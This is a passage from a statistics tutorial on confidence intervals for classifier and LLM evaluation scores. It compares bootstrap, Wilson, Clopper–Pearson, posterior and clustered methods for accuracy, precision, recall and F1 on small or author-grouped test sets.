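Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper end. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts −1.96 to 0.025 and +1.96 to 0.975. If z₀ and a are both zero, BCa gives the same result as the percentile interval.

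The *bias correction*, z₀, measures whether the resampled scores are centred on the original one:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled scores below the original score)

If exactly half of the bootstrap estimates are below the original estimate, z₀ is zero. In the example, the share is 49.1%, counting half of the ties as below, so z₀ is −0.022.

The *acceleration*, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true score changes. To estimate it, the program leaves out one text at a time and recalculates the score. For each text, it then subtracts the score without that text from the average of all these scores. Calling the result D, the formula is

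a = ΣD³ / (6 × (ΣD²)^(3/2)).

In the example, leaving out a true positive lowers F1 to 0.825, leaving out an error raises it to 0.840, and leaving out a true negative does not change it. There are only 14 errors, but each has more than twice the effect of a true positive. This makes the values of D lopsided, and a is −0.022. Together the two corrections replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 1.8th and 96.7th, which moves both ends of the interval down.

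When the score is accuracy, z₀ depends noticeably on how ties are counted. About 11% of resamples have exactly 14 errors and so tie with the observed accuracy of 0.93, and another 43% have a lower accuracy. If the program counts only the lower ones, z₀ is −0.18, which looks like a considerable bias although resampled accuracy has none. The manual of MedCalc, a statistics program, recommends adding half of the ties, which changes z₀ to −0.04 and the interval from 0.88–0.955 to about 0.89–0.96. F1 takes many more values, so fewer than 1% of its resamples tie and adding half of them hardly matters.

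#### Choosing between them

In theory, BCa becomes accurate faster than the others as the test set grows. DiCiccio and Efron show that the coverage error at each end shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the normal interval. This result is for large samples, and one of their examples suggests caution with small ones. For a correlation measured on 20 patients, the exact 90% interval under a normal distribution was 0.47 to 0.86. BCa matched it when the resamples came from a fitted normal distribution, but gave 0.55 to 0.85 when they came from the patients themselves, which is how a classifier's texts are resampled.

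For accuracy in the running example, the normal, percentile and basic intervals all run from about 0.895 to 0.965. For F1, the ends of the percentile and BCa intervals differ by less than 0.01, so either is reasonable with test sets of this size. Researchers should avoid the basic interval. In simulations with fewer positives or scores closer to 1, the percentile interval is often too narrow, and a version that adds artificial counts to the confusion matrix works better. Researchers should choose which interval to report before seeing the results.

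### The number of resamples and the seed

The recommended number of resamples has risen as computers have become faster. Hesterberg reports that Efron and Tibshirani's 1993 textbook suggested 200 for a standard error, or as few as 25, and 1,000 for an interval. DiCiccio and Efron used 2,000 for intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use.

An interval needs more resamples than a standard error because the interval's ends depend on the few most extreme scores. With 200 resamples, only five scores lie below the 2.5th percentile. The table shows how much the F1 results typically vary between bootstrap runs on the same 200 texts.

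| Resamples | Typical variation in the standard error of 0.046 | Typical variation in each end of the percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

Hesterberg also derives a stricter requirement, that the share of resampled scores below the true 2.5th percentile be between 2.25% and 2.75% in 95% of runs. With B resamples, the standard deviation of that share is √(0.025 × 0.975 / B). For 1.96 times this value to be at most 0.0025, B must be at least about 15,000. This is still a very small calculation for a few hundred texts, so there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000 resamples.

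Only labelling more texts can make up for a small test set. Drawing more resamples reduces only the variation in the table above, which comes from the simulation. With a million resamples, the standard error of F1 would settle at 0.046, because that is how much F1 varies between samples of 200 texts. If the 200 texts happened to be unusually easy for the classifier, every resample would be drawn from those same easy texts.

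The bootstrap can help a researcher plan a larger test set. Drawing 800 rows at a time from the 200 estimates the standard error with 800 texts, which is about 0.023 for F1. Hesterberg describes this as a *what-if* calculation and warns against reporting the resulting interval, which would imply more precision than 200 texts can provide.

Because resampling is random, two people who bootstrap the same data get slightly different intervals. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) lists this as a drawback of the method. The difference is most visible for scores that change in steps. In the running example, the lower end of the percentile interval for accuracy drops from 0.895 to 0.890 if at least 2.5% of resamples have 22 or more errors. The expected share is 2.4%, but in about three of every ten runs with 10,000 resamples, the share reaches 2.5% by chance.

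A researcher can make the result reproducible by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, and reporting it with the number of resamples. The researcher should choose the seed before the first run. If a conclusion changes with the seed, the researcher should use more resamples. If the conclusion still depends on the third decimal place, the data can't support it.

### Rare categories

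A resample may contain no positive texts. With 40 positives among 200 texts this almost never happens, but with 3 it happens in about 5% of resamples, and with 2 in about 13%. Recall is undefined in such a resample because its formula divides by the number of positives. F1 is zero if there are false positives and undefined if there are none.

How the program treats these resamples can determine the interval. If the test set has 3 positives and the program gives all of these resamples an F1 of zero, more than 2.5% of the scores are zero, so the lower end of the percentile interval is also zero. If the program drops them, as Anglin does in simulations, the lower end may be higher, but the interval then describes only samples that contain at least one positive. Researchers should report which rule they used and how many resamples it affected. If it affected more than a handful, the test set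 has too few positives for a useful interval, and labelling more positives is better than either rule.

Macro F1 has the same problem in every small category. The payee test set has 168 names, of which only two are bars, so about 13% of resamples contain no bars. Suppose the F1 scores of the other three categories in one of these resamples are the same as in the full test set. If the software counts Bar's F1 as zero, macro F1 is 0.70. If it leaves Bar out of the average, macro F1 is 0.94. Default settings differ between programs, so researchers should check what theirs does and make sure every resample uses the full list of categories.

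Even when every resample contains every category, a small category can account for most of the uncertainty in macro F1. By the delta-method formula, Bar's F1 of 0.40 has a standard error of roughly 0.20, while the other three categories have standard errors between 0.01 and 0.04. Most of the uncertainty in macro F1 therefore comes from the eight names that the model called Bar. André and colleagues compared interval methods on medical images and likewise found that macro-averaged scores need more observations than micro-averaged ones for reliable intervals. Publishing an interval for each category shows readers where the uncertainty comes from.

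### Stratified resampling

*Stratified resampling* draws from each group of texts separately and keeps the group sizes fixed. In the running example, the program would draw 40 rows from the 40 positives and 160 from the 160 negatives. Every resample would then contain positives, which makes the method appealing for rare categories.

In general, however, Hesterberg advises resampling the way the original data were drawn. If the 200 texts are a simple random sample, another sample might have contained 33 positives or 47, and F1 depends on that number. Keeping the number at 40 in every resample leaves out this variation and lowers the standard error of F1 from about 0.046 to 0.043. The difference is small here, but the lower figure measures only how much F1 would vary if every test set had exactly 20% positives.

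Stratified resampling is correct when the researcher fixed the group sizes. In the earlier oversampling example, a researcher labelled 500 texts that matched a keyword list and 450 that did not, and gave them weights of 2 and 20. The program should draw 500 rows from the first group and 450 from the second, keep each text's weight, and calculate the weighted F1. The weighted F1 of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.056. Around four fifths of the variance comes from the second group, where each text counts ten times as much, so additional labels would help most there.

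Very small groups cause another error, because the bootstrapped standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The error is negligible for 200 texts, but in stratified resampling n is the size of each group rather than the total. Hesterberg encountered a British government survey with two people in each group, where the bootstrapped standard error would have been 29% too small. A group of 40 positives causes an error of only about 1%, but dividing the texts by category, source and year could easily produce groups of two or three.

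### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap measures only the error that comes from the random choice of test texts, and it takes the reference labels as they are. In the earlier example, 12 wrong labels lowered the measured F1 from 0.83 to 0.72. Bootstrapping the test set with those labels gives a standard error of about 0.055 and a normal interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.83. If the same annotators labelled 2,000 texts and made mistakes at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.69 to 0.75, which excludes the true value of 0.83.

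The interval also can't correct a score that the researcher has inflated by choosing among prompts. In the earlier example of twenty equally good prompts, the highest F1 averaged 0.89 instead of 0.83, and bootstrapping that prompt's answers would produce an interval around 0.89. Every resample comes from the texts on which that prompt was lucky, so the resampled scores are inflated too.

The percentile interval of 0.73 to 0.91 applies only to the collection from which the researcher drew the test set. On other texts, the true score can be far outside it. The same classifier's F1 was about 0.40 in the earlier collection with 2% positives, and resampling the original 200 texts would not reveal that drop.

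The bootstrap also keeps the model's answers fixed, so the interval doesn't include any variation in those answers between runs. Determining which of two models is better requires resampling both models' answers to the same texts together, rather than comparing their separate intervals.

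## Where the bootstrap fails on small samples, and which intervals work better

Suppose a test set contains 20 positive texts and the classifier finds all of them, giving a recall of 1. Recall is also 1 in every resample, because there are no missed positives to draw, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. The BCa interval does too, because its endpoints come from the same resampled scores. The normal interval also has no width, since the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0. All three intervals exclude any recall below 1, yet a classifier that misses one positive in twenty on average would still find all 20 about 36% of the time.

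*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports 95% intervals for language models on a mathematics competition with 15 questions. For some models, both the normal and the bootstrap intervals had zero width. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

The *Wilson interval*, calculated with a formula from 1927, runs from 0.84 to 1 for 20 correct classifications out of 20. It needs no simulation and takes one line in a spreadsheet.

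### How often the usual intervals miss

Statisticians call the normal interval for a proportion the *Wald interval*:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

Anglin measured each method's coverage in simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts, for true values between 0.5 and 0.95. With 20 texts and a true value of 0.95, the Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals each contained the true value in 66% of the simulated samples. The next table lists the possible samples in this case and shows where the Wald interval fails.

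| Wrong answers out of 20 | Chance | Wald interval | Contains 0.95? | Wilson interval | Contains 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 1.00 to 1.00 | No | 0.84 to 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 37.7% | 0.85 to 1.05 | Yes | 0.76 to 0.99 | Yes |
| 2 | 18.9% | 0.77 to 1.03 | Yes | 0.70 to 0.97 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.69 to 1.01 | Yes | 0.64 to 0.948 | No |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.62 to 0.98 | Yes | 0.58 to 0.92 | No |
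| 5 or more | 0.3% | Lower | No | Lower | No |

Adding up the rows gives an exact coverage of 64% for the Wald interval, close to the simulated 66%. Almost all the intervals that miss the true value come from samples with no errors. With 10 texts, 60% of samples have no errors, and coverage in Anglin's simulations fell to 40% for the Wald interval and 38% for the bootstrap.

The Wilson interval covers the true value 92% of the time here, also below 95%. But it misses when the classifier scores unusually low on the sample, so it understates the classifier's performance. The Wald interval misses when the score is unusually high, which is when the researcher is most likely to be pleased with the result and publish it.

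When the true value is 0.95, more than 5% of samples with fewer than 59 texts contain no errors, so the Wald and percentile intervals can't reach 95% coverage at those sizes. At a true value of 0.98, the threshold rises to 149 texts. For recall, these must all be positives, and finding 149 of them in a collection with 5% positives requires labelling about 3,000 texts.

The running example has 40 positives. If the classifier's true recall is 0.85, the Wald interval covers it in 94% of samples, close to the nominal 95%. However, the interval lies entirely above the true recall in 4.9% of samples and entirely below it in only 1.2%. If the true recall is 0.95, coverage drops to 87%. The Wilson interval covers the true recall in 96% of samples when it is 0.85 and in 95% when it is 0.95.

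### Intervals for accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy, precision and recall are proportions, so the same formulas work for all three. In these formulas, n is the number of texts that count towards the score, X is the number of successes among them, p is X/n and z is 1.96. For recall in the running example, n is 40 and X is 34.

#### Wilson

The Wald interval uses the standard error at the observed score, and that standard error is zero when the score is perfect. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true value that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error at that true value. If a model classifies 20 out of 20 texts correctly, the observed score is 1. A true value of 0.84 would give a standard error of 0.082, putting the observed score 1.95 standard errors away, so the interval includes 0.84. It excludes 0.83 because the distance would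 be 2.02 standard errors.

Finding the two limits means solving a quadratic equation, which gives:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The middle of this interval is a weighted average of the observed score and 0.5. The weight on 0.5 is z²/(n + z²), which is 9% for 40 texts and 2% for 200.

#### Agresti–Coull

This simplified version of the Wilson interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. With p′ = (X + 2)/(n + 4), the interval is

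p′ ± z × √(p′(1 − p′)/(n + 4)).

It can still extend past 1, in which case researchers cut it off there.

#### Clopper–Pearson

The lower limit is the true value at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit is the true value at which a score at least as low would have that probability. Both limits are percentiles of a *beta distribution*, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 that most statistical software includes:

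2.5th percentile of Beta(X, n − X + 1) to 97.5th percentile of Beta(X + 1, n − X)

If every answer is correct, the upper limit is 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% for independent texts, whatever the true value is, but is usually wider than necessary. Lam and colleagues quote a review by Brown and colleagues (2001) that calls it "wastefully conservative".

#### Beta posterior

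A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true value is before seeing the data. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the distribution after seeing the data, called the *posterior*, is Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1). Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the endpoints of a 95% *credible interval*. Given the prior and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many people mistakenly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way. Credible intervals can also have good coverage in the usual sense, which simulations can check.

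The next table gives all five intervals for the running example and for the 20 correct answers.

| Interval | 20 of 20 | Accuracy, 186 of 200 | Recall, 34 of 40 | Precision, 34 of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.895 to 0.965 | 0.739 to 0.961 | 0.691 to 0.928 |
| Wilson | 0.839 to 1.000 | 0.886 to 0.958 | 0.709 to 0.929 | 0.667 to 0.900 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.806 to 1.000 | 0.885 to 0.958 | 0.704 to 0.932 | 0.663 to 0.902 |
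| Clopper–Pearson | 0.832 to 1.000 | 0.885 to 0.961 | 0.702 to 0.943 | 0.659 to 0.914 |
| Beta posterior | 0.839 to 0.999 | 0.886 to 0.958 | 0.708 to 0.928 | 0.666 to 0.900 |

The last four intervals are so similar that the choice among them hardly matters. The Wald interval differs mainly for recall and precision, where both of its endpoints are about three percentage points higher than Wilson's. A researcher who needs a recall of at least 0.72 would accept this classifier using the Wald interval but not using the Wilson interval.

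### Intervals for F1

The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to F1. Lam and colleagues published a formula-based interval for F1 in 2023, but Anglin later wrote that none was readily available and therefore used the bootstrap.

#### The Wilson indirect method

Lam and colleagues calculate a Wilson interval for F*, the proportion TP / (TP + FP + FN) used in the previous section to derive the standard error of F1. They then convert both ends to F1 with the formula F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*). In the running example, the Wilson interval for F* is 0.568 to 0.818, which converts to 0.725 to 0.900 for F1. The conversion keeps the coverage unchanged because F1 always rises with F*, so the converted interval contains the true F1 exactly when the original contains the true F*.

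Lam and colleagues also propose a "direct" version, which applies Wilson's reasoning to F1 itself and requires solving a fourth-degree equation. Its coverage is about the same as the indirect version's, but the indirect version is easier to calculate and gives narrower intervals when F1 is high, so there is little reason to use the direct one for a good classifier.

#### The Dirichlet posterior

Bowyer and colleagues extend the beta posterior to the whole confusion matrix by estimating the population's shares of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The prior treats every combination of these shares as equally likely. The posterior is then a *Dirichlet distribution*, the equivalent of a beta distribution for several shares that add up to 1, and its parameters are the four counts, each plus one. A program draws thousands of confusion matrices from this posterior,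 calculates F1 for each and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

A researcher can compute the interval for F1 without the simulation, because F* follows Beta(TP + 1, FP + FN + 2) under this posterior. They can look up the percentiles of F* and convert them to F1. In the running example, the distribution is Beta(35, 16) and the interval for F1 is 0.713 to 0.892. Simulation is still useful for scores without such a shortcut.

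A prior that treats all combinations of the four shares (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) as equally likely gives F1 an even chance of being below 0.45. That is pessimistic for a modern LLM classifier, and it pulls the interval down when there are few positives.

#### The pseudo-count bootstrap

Anglin proposes a small change to the ordinary bootstrap. Before resampling, the program adds one made-up text to each cell of the confusion matrix. The 200 texts become 204, with 35 true positives, 7 false negatives, 9 false positives and 153 true negatives, and the program draws 204 texts at a time:

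```
counts = [34 + 1, 6 + 1, 8 + 1, 152 + 1]
repeat for b = 1 to 10000:
    TP, FN, FP, TN = draw 204 texts in proportion to counts
    score[b] = 2*TP / (2*TP + FP + FN)
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of score
```

The resulting interval is about 0.713 to 0.896. The made-up errors ensure that some resamples contain errors even if the test set had none. The score to report is still the original 0.829, since the extra texts are only for calculating the interval. For recall or precision, the method adds one success and one failure. Anglin also tried adding two of each, which could overcorrect and make the upper end too low.

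The pseudo-count bootstrap and the Dirichlet posterior are almost the same method. Both centre on the four counts with one added to each, and the shares they draw vary by nearly the same amount. The main practical difference is that the bootstrap draws whole texts, so it can produce a perfect score.

#### When the F1 intervals disagree

The choice of interval matters much more when there are few positives. Suppose a test set has 50 texts, only 5 of them positive, and the classifier labels all 50 correctly.

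| Interval for F1 | Running example, F1 = 0.829 | 5 positives, no errors, F1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.730 to 0.909 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson indirect | 0.725 to 0.900 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Dirichlet posterior | 0.713 to 0.892 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 0.713 to 0.896 | 0.57 to 1.00 |

In the running example, the methods' intervals differ by less than 0.02 at either end. With 5 positives, the lower end depends heavily on the method. The Dirichlet and pseudo-count intervals reach below 0.6 because both methods add two made-up errors and one made-up success to the five real texts. The Dirichlet interval also excludes every F1 above 0.98. If the true F1 were 0.99, no sample with five relevant texts could produce a Dirichlet interval that contains it.

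Made-up texts distort macro F1 more when there are more categories. The payee classifier has four, so its confusion matrix has 16 cells, 12 of them errors. Adding one text to every cell lowers its macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.73 before any resampling. None of the simulations described below tested this case. It is safer to calculate the Wilson indirect interval for each category's F1. Bar, with two true positives and six false positives, has an F1 of 0.40 and an interval of 0.13 to 0.74.

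### What the simulations found

The simulations that support these methods assume different true values, which explains much of the variation in their results.

#### Accuracy, precision and recall

Anglin found that the Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 0.925 at any true value or sample size tested. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 0.89, with 11 texts and a true value of 0.95, and its coverage was usually within 0.025 of the target. The pseudo-count bootstrap also had coverage of about 0.95 throughout. BCa improved on the percentile interval but was still unreliable with fewer than about 50 texts when the true value was 0.90, and with fewer than about 75 when it was 0.95.

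Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and beta posterior intervals had close to the intended coverage at every size.

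The beta posterior does well partly because of this design. If the true values come from the same distribution that the prior assumes, a 95% credible interval must have a coverage of exactly 95% on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, in which they drew the true values from other distributions, for example with most accuracies near 0.83. In those tests, the beta posterior's intervals were too wide on small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem soon faded as the sample grew.

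Arawjo simulated 2,000 samples for each combination of sample size and true pass rate, using twelve pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98. A second set of simulations drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. The table shows the average coverage.

| Interval and data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, synthetic | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
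| BCa bootstrap, synthetic | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Wald, synthetic | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Wilson, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Percentile bootstrap, real | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Wilson, real | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The bootstrap and Wald rows are nearly identical because, for a proportion, the bootstrap approximately reproduces the Wald interval, except that its endpoints can only change in steps of one text.

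The percentile bootstrap's coverage was only 0.17 in its worst combination, while the Wilson interval's never fell below 0.91. The beta posterior did well on average, but its coverage dropped to 0.81 in its worst case. Coverage can fall about that low with 10 texts and a true value of 0.98, because a single error puts the top of the beta interval at 0.977, just below the true value, and 18% of samples contain at least one error.

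The *Jeffreys interval*, a beta posterior that adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, had a worst coverage of 0.89. It balanced width and coverage slightly better overall than Wilson did. Arawjo still recommends Wilson for pass/fail data, to keep to non-Bayesian methods.

#### F1

Lam and colleagues simulated a million test sets for each combination of six sizes and three kinds of classifier. The next table shows coverage for a classifier with precision and recall of 0.80 when half the texts are positive. The Wald interval here is the F1 score plus or minus 1.96 times its delta-method standard error.

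| Test texts | Wald | Wilson indirect | Clopper–Pearson, converted from F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| 500 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.957 |

These conditions make F1 easy to estimate. Half the texts are positive, so even the smallest test set has about 15 texts that count towards F1, and the true F1 is well below 1. Lam and colleagues did not test rare categories. But the number of true positives among the texts that count is binomial, so the Wilson indirect interval has the same coverage as an ordinary Wilson interval for a sample of that many texts. Anglin's and Arawjo's results for the ordinary interval therefore suggest that the indirect interval's coverage would rarely fall below 0.9, even for rare categories, provided at least 10 or so texts count towards F1.

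Anglin simulated a rarer category, with only 10% of the texts positive. Precision and recall each took six values from 0.50 to 0.95, and the test sets had 30 to 500 texts. Anglin drew 1,000 test sets for each combination and resampled each one 2,000 times. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 texts its coverage was often still below 95%. The pseudo-count version almost always had at least 95% coverage.

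Bowyer and colleagues also tested F1, and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, while intervals from the Dirichlet posterior came close to the intended coverage. They again drew the true confusion matrices from the Dirichlet prior, under which half the texts are positive on average and most classifiers are poor. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the intervals perform for a good classifier and a rare category. Anglin's simulation covers that case with the nearly identical pseudo-count method, so it is better evidence for both methods.

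### Why the recommendations differ

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends normal-approximation standard errors for language-model evaluations. These rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated, because a formula gives the same standard error without simulation. Bowyer and colleagues reject intervals based on this theorem for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo "strongly" advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, while Anglin recommends a corrected bootstrap for F1 even on very small samples.

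Miller and Bowyer et al. disagree mostly about sample size. Miller's argument assumes many questions, and two of the three benchmarks in the opening example have thousands. Bowyer et al. agree that the normal approximation works at that scale, but they deliberately give no exact cut-off because the number of texts required depends on the situation.

The normal approximation needs larger test sets as classifiers improve, because its quality depends on the number of errors as well as the number of texts. Miller's example also includes a benchmark with 164 questions, on which one fictional model scores about 84%. At that score, the Wald interval is 0.779 to 0.892 and the Wilson interval is 0.771 to 0.884, so the choice is unimportant. But if the model had answered 161 questions correctly, the Wald interval would be 0.961 to 1.002 and the Wilson interval 0.948 to 0.994. The largest plausible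 error rate would then be 3.9% by the Wald method and 5.2% by the Wilson method.

The assumed true values also explain why the same method looks worse in one study than in another. With 100 items, the Wald interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations and 91.3% of the time in Arawjo's synthetic ones. Seven of Arawjo's twelve pass rates are within 0.10 of 0 or 1, compared with about a fifth of Bowyer and colleagues' true values. Coverage was higher on Arawjo's real benchmark scores, which were probably less extreme, judging by their wider bootstrap intervals (0.24 on average, compared with 0.18 for the synthetic data). Arawjo's synthetic results are the better guide for anyone who expects a recall of 0.95 or more.

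The F1 results appear to conflict because F1 ignores true negatives, and the two studies had different proportions of them. Lam and colleagues' Wald interval had 94% coverage with 100 texts, about 60 of which affected F1. Anglin's percentile bootstrap mostly had coverage below 90% with 30 to 100 texts, but in that study a classifier with precision and recall of 0.80 would have only about 12 texts in 100 that affected F1. A cut-off such as "100 items" is therefore misleading for F1 unless it counts only the texts that aren't true negatives.

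Miller's advice differs from the rest because it is for metrics that are averages. The central limit theorem applies directly to averages, but a classifier's F1 is not an average over texts. Miller does mention F1, but as a score for each answer, and the benchmark result is the average of these scores. For a classifier's F1, the normal approximation also needs the delta method, which makes it less reliable on small samples.

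Arawjo and Anglin both found that the ordinary percentile bootstrap is overconfident on small samples. Their bootstrap results don't really conflict, since Arawjo tested several versions on averages and pass rates but did not test the pseudo-count version or F1. Arawjo's limit of 100 items reflects where the simulations stopped, not where the bootstrap becomes accurate. With 100 items, the bootstrap's coverage on synthetic pass rates was still only 0.91.

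### Which interval to use

The next table combines these results. Its cut-offs are judgements, because no single study tested all the cases. "Relevant texts" means all texts for accuracy, the reference positives for recall, the texts the classifier labelled positive for precision, and all texts except the true negatives for F1. The table assumes that the texts are independent. If some share an author, the interval needs to be wider.

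| Score | Sample | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recall or precision | Fewer than 300 relevant texts, or fewer than 30 errors | Wilson or Agresti–Coull |
| Accuracy, recall or precision | At least 300 relevant texts, with at least 30 errors and 30 successes | Wilson; Wald differs by about half a point or less |
| Accuracy, recall or precision, where coverage must never fall below 95% | Any | Clopper–Pearson |
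| F1 for one category | Fewer than 100 relevant texts, or F1 close to 1 | Wilson indirect, or the pseudo-count bootstrap |
| F1 for one category | At least 100 relevant texts, and F1 not close to 1 | Wilson indirect; percentile and BCa are also fine |
| Macro F1 | At least 30 relevant texts in every category | Percentile or BCa bootstrap |
| Macro F1 | Fewer than 30 relevant texts in some category | No well-tested choice; report a Wilson indirect interval for each category |
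| Weighted scores from an oversampled test set | Enough labelled texts and errors in every group | Bootstrap within each group |

Lam and colleagues give a real example of F1 intervals with at least 100 relevant texts. They trained a model to find suggestions in posts on a software forum and tested it on 833 posts. It correctly flagged 77 posts, wrongly flagged 44 and missed 10, for an F1 of 0.740. The Wald interval was 0.674 to 0.807 and the Wilson indirect interval was 0.669 to 0.801. With 131 relevant texts and many errors, the two methods lead to the same conclusion.

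## Texts that share an author, and models that answer differently each time

The intervals described so far treat every test text as an independent draw. Ten posts by one person are not independent, because a classifier that mislabels that person's sarcasm will probably get several of them wrong. An ordinary interval is then too narrow, sometimes by a factor of two or three. Models also add variation, since a model given the same prompt and text can return a different label the next day. This distorts the interval less, but researchers have to decide how many times to run the classifier and which score to report.

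### Effective sample size

Suppose the 200 texts of the running example come from 20 authors, with ten texts each. The *intra-class correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between authors:

ρ = between-author variance / (between-author variance + within-author variance)

A ρ of 0 means the classifier is equally accurate for every author, and a ρ of 1 means it gets each author's texts either all right or all wrong. At an accuracy of 0.93, the total variance is 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.065. A ρ of 0.1 then means the authors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

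The *design effect* is the factor by which shared authors increase the variance of the score. With B texts per author, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1) = 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9.

Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is 200/1.9, or about 105. The 200 texts carry as much information as 105 texts by 105 different people. The standard error of accuracy grows by a factor of the square root of 1.9, from 0.018 to 0.025.

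The next table shows how the same 200 texts lose information as they come from fewer authors, with ρ = 0.1 throughout.

| Authors | Texts per author | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.1 | 182 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 105 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.9 | 41 | 0.040 |

Labelling more texts from the same 20 authors soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed 20/0.1, or 200. Anglin gives a similar example with 400 texts, a true value of 0.90 and the same ρ. The margin of error is ±0.043 if the texts come from 40 authors and ±0.093 if they come from 8.

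For recall, B is the number of positive texts per author. If the 40 positives are spread evenly, each author has two, and the design effect is only 1.1. If four authors wrote all 40, the design effect rises to 1.9 and the effective sample size for recall falls to 21.

When authors contribute different numbers of texts, the average is a reasonable substitute for B unless the numbers are very unequal. The correct B is the sum of the squared numbers of texts divided by their total. If one author wrote 105 of the 200 texts and the other 19 wrote five each, the average is still ten, but the correct B is 57.5 and the true design effect is 6.65.

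### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Each text has a score s of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s̄ is the accuracy:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)/n²)

SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every pair of different texts by the same author and counts each pair in both orders. At an accuracy of 0.93, each time a pair is counted, two errors add 0.86, two right answers add 0.005, and one of each subtracts 0.065. The result is therefore large when errors cluster in the texts of a few authors.

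When every author has the same number of texts, a shortcut gives the clustered standard error from each author's error count. In the running example, the classifier makes 14 errors, or 0.7 per author on average. Suppose it makes no errors for twelve authors, one each for five, and two, three and four for the remaining three. Subtracting 0.7 from each author's count, squaring the results and adding them up gives 24.2. The clustered standard error is the square root of 24.2 divided by the number of texts, 200, which gives 0.025.

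The same counts can also provide an estimate of ρ through an analysis of variance, the method Anglin uses:

ρ = (M₁ − M₂) / (M₁ + (B − 1)M₂)

M₁, which is B times the variance of the authors' accuracies, is 0.127 here. M₂, the average variance within authors, is 0.059. The resulting estimate of ρ is 0.10. Anglin doesn't report which values of ρ are typical in psychology, but notes that such benchmarks would help researchers plan sample sizes.

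Miller measured the effect on three language model tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which contains each maths problem in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86, so its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the difference was only 10%. None of these tests is a text classification task, but sentences cut from one document are grouped in the same way as questions about one passage.

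### Resampling authors instead of texts

F1 needs a bootstrap that keeps each author's texts together. The *cluster bootstrap* works like this:

1. List the authors in the test set.
2. Draw as many authors as there are on the list, at random with replacement.
3. Put all the texts of each drawn author into the resample. An author drawn twice contributes every text twice.
4. Calculate F1 on the resample.
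5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times, and calculate the standard error and interval as usual.

The *hierarchical bootstrap* changes the third step. For each drawn author, the program draws from that author's texts with replacement, as many as the author has, so some texts may appear more than once and others not at all.

With the error counts above, the cluster bootstrap and Miller's formula both give a standard error of 0.025 for accuracy. The hierarchical bootstrap gives a larger value, 0.029, because its second draw counts some of the noise twice. Each author has only ten texts, so observed accuracies already differ between authors partly by chance, and drawing again from those ten texts adds more of the same noise.

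### What happens when researchers ignore authors

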